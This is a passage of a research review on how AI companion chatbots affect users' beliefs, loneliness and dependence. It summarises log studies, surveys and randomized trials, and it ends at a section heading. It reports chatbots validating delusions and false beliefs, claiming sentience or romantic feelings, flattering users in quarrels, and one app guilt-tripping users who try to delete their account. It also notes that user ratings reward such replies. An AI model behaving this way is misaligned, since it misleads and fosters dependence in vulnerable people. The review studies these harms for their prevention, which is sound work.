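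Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which chatbots echo users but never influence them. It matched the logs far worse (the likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988, when about 8 would have been significant). This is the best evidence so far from real conversations that chatbots and users influence each other, as the simulations of paranoid users had suggested.

It still doesn't show that chatbots cause delusions. The method tests whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, and they could do so without changing the user's mind. Suppose a man who already believes he has built a time machine writes "So when do we start?" The software doesn't flag his message as delusional, but it does flag the chatbot's reply, which states the belief explicitly. When the man mentions the machine in his next message, the chatbot appears to have influenced him. The software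 missed 20% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, so such misses were common enough to matter.

The finding about chatbots' self-influence suggests that starting a new chat could protect users. A language model's input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, so a false claim it made an hour ago can still affect what it writes. A new chat removes that claim unless the product's memory or the user carries it over. One of Moore's participants had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one conversation after another. The evidence that new chats help is only indirect, because the statistical model assumes that all influence resets to zero at the start of each conversation and doesn't test whether it does.

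The study also covers only messages that endorse delusions, so we can't tell from it whether a user recovers faster when the chatbot disputes them. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has said something harmful, which is a different skill from handling a user's first strange message well.

### Overreliance and harm in donated chats

Nguyen and colleagues studied chats from users who had not come forward to report harm. They coded 114 transcripts from 110 adults on Character.AI and Replika, after setting aside 41 that were purely role-play. Their taxonomy of relational risks separates how a person relies on a companion from what happens to the person as a result. It lists 14 overreliance behaviors, such as letting the companion judge whether one's feelings are justified or saying that only the companion meets one's needs. It also lists 35 harms, which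 range from sadness and lost confidence to damaged relationships and isolation.

Coders counted a harm only if the conversation tied it to the AI. One man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. His anger and distress at that reply count as harm under this rule, but his grief about his wife doesn't. Three to five people coded each transcript, and they kept a code only if most of them agreed.

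This split explains how 63.2% of the conversations could show overreliance behaviors while only 10.5% (12 transcripts) showed harm. Even in conversations with these behaviors, most of what people wrote was ordinary. Only 9.8% of all user turns contained such a behavior, and five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of those turns.

The 63.2% is a poor estimate of how many users are overreliant. The most widespread behavior was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking an AI about its life as a spy. Another was talking about one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behavior establishes a problem. The harms they report are also mostly mild. Of 117 instances, 37 were unspecified negative emotions, 14 were anger and one was a divorce.

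The coders found that overreliance often occurred alongside harm, but this is partly because their categories overlap, with "emotional dependence" listed as a behavior and "dependency" as a harm. The individual cases are more informative. One woman confided in a companion about her boyfriend, asked it how to handle him, and felt sad that she had no one else to vent to. She told it that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and everything went badly. Confiding in a chatbot is common and usually harmless, but it looks more worrying when the person also lets it make her decisions and has nobody else to ask.

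### A week of ordinary conversations

The broadest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for three ways a chatbot might reduce a person's control over their own life: distorting their beliefs, making their moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that should reflect their values. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in finding few such cases, but some of the results are unflattering.

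The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, including cases where Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

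These averages understate the risk in conversations with companions. About 40% of the sampled conversations were about software development, and less than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by validating what the user already thought and seldom by inventing facts. Users rarely tested those beliefs. This pattern resembles that of the simulated sycophant, which misled people without lying.

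The finding with the most direct consequences for training comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments in ways that went against their values, often because they had come to regret it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect regret but not delusion, since a deluded user is likely to be pleased. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

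Sharma and colleagues then checked whether training would reward such replies. They used 360 invented prompts, designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged replies that took over. This is better than raw user approval would suggest, but it offers no protection against such replies.

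The more attached, dependent or vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the researchers found these problems. Among conversations with marked dependence on Claude, about a quarter described a support network that had collapsed. Most of these users had some support, but with gaps, and a smaller group had strong support. So having friends doesn't rule out heavy reliance on a chatbot, but it's impossible to say whether it makes such reliance less likely without knowing how much support other users had.

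### What a safeguard should watch

Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages to Moore's participants, yet severe distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations. These figures can both be right because the samples differ. Moore's team selected people because something had gone wrong, while most people in the Claude sample were writing code or asking ordinary questions. Nguyen's sample falls between the two, since everyone in it used companion apps but harm was not their reason for taking part. They did volunteer their chats, though, and people with embarrassing or painful ones may have kept them private.

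The harmed users' logs show what a severe spiral contains, but not which features are warning signs, because nobody has coded the logs of similar users who stayed well. The donated chats partly fill that gap. In just over half of them, the user treated the AI as a genuine companion, so a warning system based on this alone would flag about half the users of such an app.

The Claude study shows that severe cases are rare, but it examined each conversation separately. Its rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations, which could come from 1,140 people who each had one severe conversation or from 57 people who each had twenty. The 57 people would be in far more trouble, but a filter that keeps no record of past conversations can't distinguish the two cases.

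A safeguard should therefore detect combinations of behaviors that recur across sessions. Asking a companion whether to leave a husband is not alarming by itself, but the safeguard should respond if, over several weeks, a user asks the companion about every decision, says that nobody else understands her, and panics when she reaches her message limit. The pattern over time may also differ between harms. In the Claude sample, distorted beliefs usually escalated within a conversation, while people who surrendered their judgment mostly kept returning with the next decision, so a filter that detected only escalation would miss most of them.

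An invented example shows how much it can help to look for repeated flags. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in serious trouble, and a filter flags 30% of that user's conversations but also mistakenly flags 2% of everyone else's. Among a million users with ten conversations each, acting on any single flag would identify 972 of the 1,000 people in trouble, along with about 183,000 who are fine. Requiring flags in at least three of the ten conversations would identify 617 of the people in trouble and only about 860 who are fine, but it would miss the other 383 people in trouble.

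Real filters would do worse, because their mistakes would fall more heavily on some users. A novelist writing about a conscious machine could set off the filter every day. But exempting fiction isn't safe, since one of Moore's participants began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character in it.

The evidence for tracking people across sessions is also weaker than the argument for it. Among Nguyen's participants whose chats had usable timestamps, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. The coders found only one instance of compulsive return to the companion. Timestamps would probably reveal that behavior better than the text of the chats, because someone who opens the app at 3 a.m. every night may never mention it.

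It may be better for companies to start by monitoring the chatbot's messages rather than the user's. Gemini detected chatbots' claims of sentience and romantic interest more reliably than it detected users' delusions. A company could also correct a chatbot that keeps claiming to be alive without deciding whether the user is ill. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not make such claims or express romantic or platonic attachment. Their study makes the recommendation plausible but doesn't test it, and many people use companion apps for affection.

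### Privacy and false alarms

Following users across sessions means keeping a record of some of the most intimate things they write. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that Moore's team suggests adding detection filters to chatbots but acknowledges that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could turn such records into permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. A company that earns more when users stay longer would benefit from knowing which of them struggle to log off.

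Some methods expose less of users' conversations than others. Sharma's team had software summarize conversations in groups, so researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats. This works for measuring a problem but can't help a particular person, because it deliberately hides who they are. Mehta's model needs only a yes or no for each message, so a company could keep a running tally and delete each message after labeling it. But even a tally of someone's delusional messages is sensitive, and software still has to read each message to produce it.

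Software that looks for these behaviors is likely to raise many false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues found that software could detect 12 of their 14 behaviors satisfactorily, but they tested it on samples in which one turn in five was a true example. Claims that the companion alone could meet a user's needs appeared in only 16 of 12,726 user turns. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would produce about 14 correct alarms and 254 false ones. The software they tested never detected compulsive return or no longer needing to talk to other people, which were the two rarest behaviors and are among the most worrying.

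How much a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. Nguyen and colleagues propose mild responses matched to the behavior. If a user keeps deferring to the companion, it could ask what she thinks before giving its own view. If she says the companion is all she has, it could encourage her to think of other people she might talk to. A user who didn't need the question would lose a few seconds. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring a much more intrusive response, in which crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. This could help someone who has ignored a hotline number, but at current error rates responders would also read the private chats of many people who are fine.

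Nobody has tested either response on the users in these studies. Mehta and colleagues say their software isn't fit for diagnosis, for screening the public or for automatic enforcement, partly because it can misclassify religious belief, fiction or jokes as delusion. Tracking is easier to defend when the user has asked for it. For example, a patient could use a digital advance statement to let software watch for the pattern that came before their last episode and alert someone they have chosen.

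## Surveys and studies that follow users over time

Researchers can use surveys to ask users whether they still see friends or enjoy life, which chat logs rarely show. Surveys also reach heavy users who have come to no obvious harm, a comparison group missing from clinical records. A single survey can show how those users differ from the ones who are struggling, but researchers have to survey the same people again later to learn whether the difference came before the problems.

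### Heavy use without loneliness

Some people show signs of losing control over their chatbot use without being unusually lonely. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, and sorted them statistically into seven profiles. "Fulfilled Dependent Users" (18% of the sample) had long sessions and the highest average score for problematic use, 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. Yet they were slightly less lonely than average, had adequate social ties and said chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. "Lonely Moderate Users" (14%) scored nearly as high on problematic use but were much lonelier, had few social ties and preferred chatbots to people.

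The profiles are weaker evidence than their names suggest. Loneliness was one of the variables used to form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ in it. The groups also overlap heavily. On a measure of fit that runs from −1 to 1, the grouping scored −0.04, which means the average person was slightly closer to a neighboring group than to their own. Few participants were heavy users. About 78% kept their sessions under half an hour, and only 1.28%, roughly five people, had sessions of more than four hours.

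Across the whole sample, session length barely predicted loneliness once other traits were held constant (0.06, p = 0.13). People higher in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, tended to be lonelier (0.36), and those with larger social networks tended to be less lonely (−0.32).

The purpose of use may matter more than the amount. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined the Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users with 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of them. Few participants had named companionship as their main purpose, but users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%.

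People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being (0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.35). At the same intensity, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (−0.48, −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was smaller when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions (−0.32) or from their chats (−0.27). The positive association between intensity and well-being may partly come from the questionnaire, because it counts pride in one's chatbot use as part of intensity and unhappy users are probably less proud of their use.

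Among people who came mainly for companionship, intensity of use had almost no association with well-being (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Each standard deviation of extra self-disclosure was associated with well-being about 0.30 lower in this group, and slightly higher well-being among other users. This doesn't show that confiding hurt them, since people who are miserable have more to confide. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% of the most self-disclosing conversations. Neither the intensity pattern nor the self-disclosure pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship users from people's descriptions instead of their stated main purpose.

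### What friends do and don't change

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that people with limited offline networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. The paper supports a weaker claim because it surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether their loneliness changed.

People with small social networks had lower well-being, and so did people who used chatbots for companionship. People with smaller networks were also slightly more likely to use chatbots this way, by about three percentage points per standard deviation of network size. But the two disadvantages didn't make each other worse. Having friends went with higher well-being by about as much among companionship users as among everyone else (the difference was 0.07, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.28). So a companion didn't seem to make up for missing friends,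 and having friends didn't seem to remove whatever lies behind the lower well-being of companionship users.

Intense use in general was associated with higher well-being, most clearly among people with few friends. The coefficient was about 0.36 for people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. These numbers also fit Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends.

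A survey in China linked using AI for company with less loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports on 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. These users scored 1.2 points lower on a three-item loneliness scale than non-users in similar circumstances. The gap was widest among people with few human ties, at 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 points among the well connected.

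The Guangzhou and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys compared different groups. Everyone in the Stanford survey used Character.AI, whereas the Guangzhou survey compared people who use AI for company with people who don't. A widow who talks to an app in the evening could be less lonely than a neighbor who talks to nobody, and still be lonelier than someone who uses the same app for fun. Older people who take up AI may also have been livelier to begin with.

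Among the 168 Guangzhou users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI tended to be lonelier. Dependence included distress when the AI was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations. Even among people who used AI equally often, each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. This supports treating overreliance separately from frequency of use. But users were surveyed only once, and loneliness itself might make people miss the chatbot more.

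### Which comes first

Suppose Ana is shy, lonely and always on a companion app, while Ben is sociable and never uses one. Comparing them makes the app look harmful even if it has never changed how Ana feels. A better test is to survey the same people several times and check whether Ana is lonelier after months when she used the app more than she usually does.

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart, for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice about life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later,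 and that after their use rose, they tended to feel more isolated still. Even small increases in use made a difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

A lasting trait such as shyness is a poor explanation for a rise in someone's loneliness, but another change around the same time could explain it. The researchers asked about several major life events. Breakups tended to come before a drop in social connection, but none of these events led people to use chatbots more.

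The evidence is weaker for the second half of the loop, in which chatbot use comes before emotional isolation. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still came before more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer came before feeling disconnected. Perhaps companions affect how lonely people feel sooner than they affect their ties to others. Or the single-question result may be a fluke, a real possibility in an exploratory study where only 979 people answered all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

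The longest follow-up of companion-app users has only two rounds. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Largely the same team ran the earlier Stanford survey, and the samples probably overlap, so this study is not independent confirmation of the earlier one.

The title's claim that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being" rests largely on use that continued to the second survey. How intensely people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). But people who started out as intense users tended to remain so (0.43), and those who were using chatbots intensely at the second survey had somewhat lower well-being than their earlier scores would predict. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association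 of −0.03 (p = 0.025). Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would therefore be expected to score about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route.

The paper's explanation is that time with chatbots replaces time with people. At the second survey, intense users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Time with people is a plausible link, but the researchers measured it only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether users saw their friends less because they were chatting or chatted because their friends had moved away. With only two surveys, they were also less able to separate changes within a person from differences between people than they would have been with more.

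People who used Character.AI more intensely at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but someone whose life had fallen apart over a chatbot might well not answer, and no adjustment can reveal what happened to them. Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests that heavy use often ends without outside help.

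*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared how people's posts changed after they took up a companion with how posts changed in a matched group. Users wrote more about other people, but they also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The groups were matched on their earlier posts, so the comparison can't account for crises that led people to seek a companion but that they never posted about.

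### Motives as an early sign

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more without leading them to lose control of that use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) looked for what precedes the loss of control by following up with 114 adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. At the end of the experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: escaping problems, having company, being entertained and getting things done. A year later, they answered ten questions about problematic use, such as whether AI interfered with their tasks or sleep.

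All four motives predicted problematic use a year later. After adjustment for age, education and mental health, the coefficients ranged from 0.33 for company to 0.20 for getting things done, with escape at 0.31. People who had endorsed any escape or social motive scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than people who had endorsed none. The sample was too small to show that any motive was worse than another. Practical motives didn't protect people here, since those with strong practical motives also had more problems later.

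What people used AI for seemed to explain most of the link between overall motivation and problematic use. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link, and frequency of use for about 18%. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend watching for a drift toward emotional use. Similarly, in the Character.AI follow-up, people who used chatbots intensely at the start later used them more for companionship (0.32), whatever their original purpose.

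The 60% is probably too high, though. The problematic-use questions are based on a questionnaire that counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem, so the outcome partly measures emotional use. The same survey also measured both emotional and problematic use, so it can't show which came first. Problematic use was not measured in 2024, so some participants may already have had the problem, and it could have shaped the motives they reported.

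Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use a year later (r = 0.03), although the two were correlated at the end (r = 0.29). Mental health status did not predict it, and neither did impulsivity, the study's closest measure of poor self-control. Only age predicted it, with older participants reporting more problems. The result for impulsivity (r = 0.06) is weak evidence that self-control doesn't matter. With 114 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.24, and more impulsive participants were less likely to return for the follow-up. Problems were also mild, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

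### What people say helped them cut down

People with serious problems are easier to find on Reddit than in a general survey. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 posts and comments by people who felt addicted, taken from 14 Reddit forums. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots taking over their thoughts or behavior, 32% described conflict with the rest of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut back; two people dreamed that they had relapsed.

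The researchers distinguished three patterns. Escapist role-play was the most common (125 entries), in which people prefer a story they are building with the chatbot to their own lives. Some of these users had struggled with excessive daydreaming for years before chatbots made their daydreams interactive. In another 86 entries, people were attached to the chatbot as a friend or partner, often out of loneliness. Only 13 entries described endlessly asking the chatbot for information. The researchers couldn't classify the rest. A program designed as if every heavy user were lonely would therefore fit many of these people poorly.

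Simply stopping, often by deleting the app, was the most common strategy but the least reliable. Thirteen entries described it as helpful and 15 did not. One user repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account and its chats but could not quit. Some products make leaving harder. Character.AI's account-deletion screen, for example, warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Replacing the chats with other activities worked better. In 18 of 19 entries, people said other creative outlets or hobbies had helped, and this seemed to suit role-players best. They wrote stories, drew, joined fan communities or role-played with human partners. One suggested choosing hobbies to match the characters, such as trying new recipes if the characters were chefs.

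Spending more time with people helped all four of the companion users who reported on it and none of the three role-players. One of the four, who had lived for years with little kind human contact, deleted the app, got back in touch with old friends and made new ones. If human company helped both groups equally, a split this complete would occur by chance only one time in 35. But the researchers compared many strategies and types of user, which makes a chance result like this more likely, and seven people are far too few to establish that the groups differ.

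Successes are probably overrepresented on Reddit, as crises are in press coverage. But the same bias should also make quitting look better than it is, and the reported results of quitting were still poor. This makes it somewhat more believable that a replacement helps.

### Secure attachment and understanding the technology

The evidence that secure attachment, the ability to be close to others without much fear of rejection, protects users comes only from studies that questioned people once. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, lists anxious attachment among the correlates of such use. Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* and also found that insecure attachment was associated with heavier or more dependent use. Yan warns that such associations,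 which come mainly from one-time surveys, do not establish that one factor predicts the other.

The evidence on whether understanding how chatbots work protects users is more indirect, because studies usually ask what users believe about a chatbot's mind and seldom test what they know. According to the same review of problematic use, users who see chatbots as sentient or warm report more of it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also links dependence to treating chatbots as human and to a lack of psychological distance from them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and found that a companion's perceived ability to think and act was among the strongest correlates of its psychological impact.

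*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found that people can bond closely with a chatbot without seeing a mind in it. The study sorted 467 American and British users into five profiles, from those who treated AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. A notice that the chatbot isn't conscious would tell many of these users something they already believe.

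The table sets out how far each candidate protection has been linked to later harm.

| Candidate protection | Link to harm | Evidence over time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline friends | Accompany higher well-being | Weak connection came before more chatbot use; no study shows that friends prevent later harm |
| Motive for use | Stronger motives predict later problematic use | One small study; practical motives were not protective |
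| Secure attachment | Insecure attachment accompanies problematic use | None in these studies |
| Self-control | No effect found | One small study of impulsivity, too small to rule out a modest effect |
| Understanding how chatbots work | Seeing a chatbot as sentient accompanies problematic use | None on knowledge itself |

The finding about motives comes from one small study, but a clinician or relative can still act on it. They could ask someone what they use the chatbot for, and ask again a few months later, to see whether a tool for work has become the person's main way of coping with a bad day.

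## Randomized experiments with users

Random assignment can separate a companion's effects on its users from differences in who chooses to use one, but only for whatever the researchers assign. A trial that randomly gives people either a voice or a text chatbot can show the effect of voice compared with text, but not the effect of choosing to talk to either one for hours.

### Companions compared with word games and strangers

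In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) paid 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes a sense of belonging to a community. However, a trial this size can easily miss a small effect. If half the participants were in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is four times the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks.

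Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human reported a larger impact on their dealings with friends and family. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that companions affect people's social lives through anthropomorphism. They scored the size of the impact regardless of its direction, so a user who said Replika had helped a lot got the same score as one who said it had done a lot of harm. They also did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as human. De Freitas notes that the pattern was absent among the word-game players, which counts against the possibility that some people simply give high ratings to everything.

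De Freitas also reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. So trying a companion doesn't always lead to a habit. But these participants started using Replika because they were paid to, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

Texting a human stranger seems to reduce loneliness more than chatting with an AI companion. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person reported feeling less lonely afterwards. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot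 did no better than the journal. The number of messages doesn't explain the difference between texting a person and chatting with the AI, since Gizmodo reports that students exchanged about eight to ten with either kind of partner.

A companion can still make someone feel better briefly. In the one-week study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a chat and fell by about 7.6 points just after it. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but so did loneliness in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. Relief after each chat therefore does not necessarily make someone less lonely over a month.

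### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

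Whether people were assigned voice or text, and which topics they were assigned, made little difference. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who spoke with it were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 for the two voices) and slightly less emotionally dependent on it (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

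Even these small differences are less reliable than they look, because comparing people at equal amounts of use partly undoes the randomization. Voice users talked for about six minutes a day on average and text users for a little over four. At six minutes a day, the comparison is therefore between average voice users and text users who were keener than most. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will look beneficial in this comparison even if it has no effect.

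The result that drew most attention was that people who spent more minutes a day with the chatbot ended the month lonelier (0.03) and more emotionally dependent on it (0.10), with more problematic use (0.04) and less socializing (−0.05). But the researchers didn't assign those minutes. A breakup in the second week could make someone lonelier and also keep her chatting at night, and Fang and colleagues' adjustment for loneliness at the start doesn't rule that out. To learn whether the time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

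Hardly any of the trial's participants used the chatbot heavily enough to worry clinicians, either. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

### Varying how much a model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, changed the model's behavior itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, $v$, that separates replies that seek a relationship from replies that avoid one. While the model was writing, they changed its internal state $h$ to

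$$h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At +1 the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in users and showed an interest in them. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. A user can't talk the model out of this as easily as out of a written instruction.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model had memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered questions a month later.

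At first, people rated the warm versions (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would see only the initial 11-point gap.

Participants' desire for the AI's company did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with a warm version of the AI were sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one (by 6.0 points). They also felt better understood (by 10.3 points) and expressed more interest in having an AI companion in the future (by 5.8 points). Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month with every version, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of that growth came in the final week, when participants were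 about to lose daily access.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, when people keep wanting something they enjoy less. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. For people who also discuss emotional matters, the estimate is one in 11. The classification placed everyone in one of four groups, so even someone whose ratings changed only slightly could be counted as showing the pattern. The pattern is at most an early sign of dependence and is far from harmful dependence.

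Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment. Of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

A month with a warm version also led people to rate AI in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and about 5 points higher on actually being conscious, though most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation did not shift the belief that AI is actually conscious. Belief that the chatbot is conscious is a common theme in delusional spirals. A 5-point shift in opinion is far from a delusion, but it shows that a model's manner can move people in that direction.

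The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, not significant). People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics (−0.06), and relied on the AI considerably more (8.6 points). Memory had mostly null effects on attachment.

### Sycophantic advice

A companion's agreement can also affect how users treat other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less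 willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also rated the advice as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return for more advice.

The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. A friendly, humanlike tone did not change how much the advice swayed people. Telling them that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but it swayed them just as much. A notice that the user is talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery.

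The experiments had neither a neutral adviser nor a group that got no advice, so they can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the trial about real quarrels, some participants may also have been in the right.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without a chatbot, and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided alone. The AI was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted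 with the AI than if they had decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions some facts and counterarguments, and that people who expect flattery discount it. Such people resemble the forewarned user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, who did much better than the naive one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI even more sycophantic, it drew people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no AI.

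The two sets of results are compatible. In both, more sycophancy left people closer to where they had started. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that an ordinary chatbot can still be better than no adviser for a decision about money. Their result is weaker evidence about a quarrel with a sister, where the user is the chatbot's only source and has a stake in being right. Their participants also made each decision within one session, whereas a companion can endorse the same grievance every night for months.

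Users' tastes may limit how far sycophancy goes. Cheng and colleagues expect the market to reward it because people preferred endorsement to disapproval. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less enjoyable and less useful than the ordinary one. People seem to like about as much agreement as they already get, which gives companies little reason to increase or reduce it.

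Sycophantic AI might also make human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does, based on a longitudinal study. Zhao and colleagues add that the study found little change in general well-being.

### Replies to a goodbye

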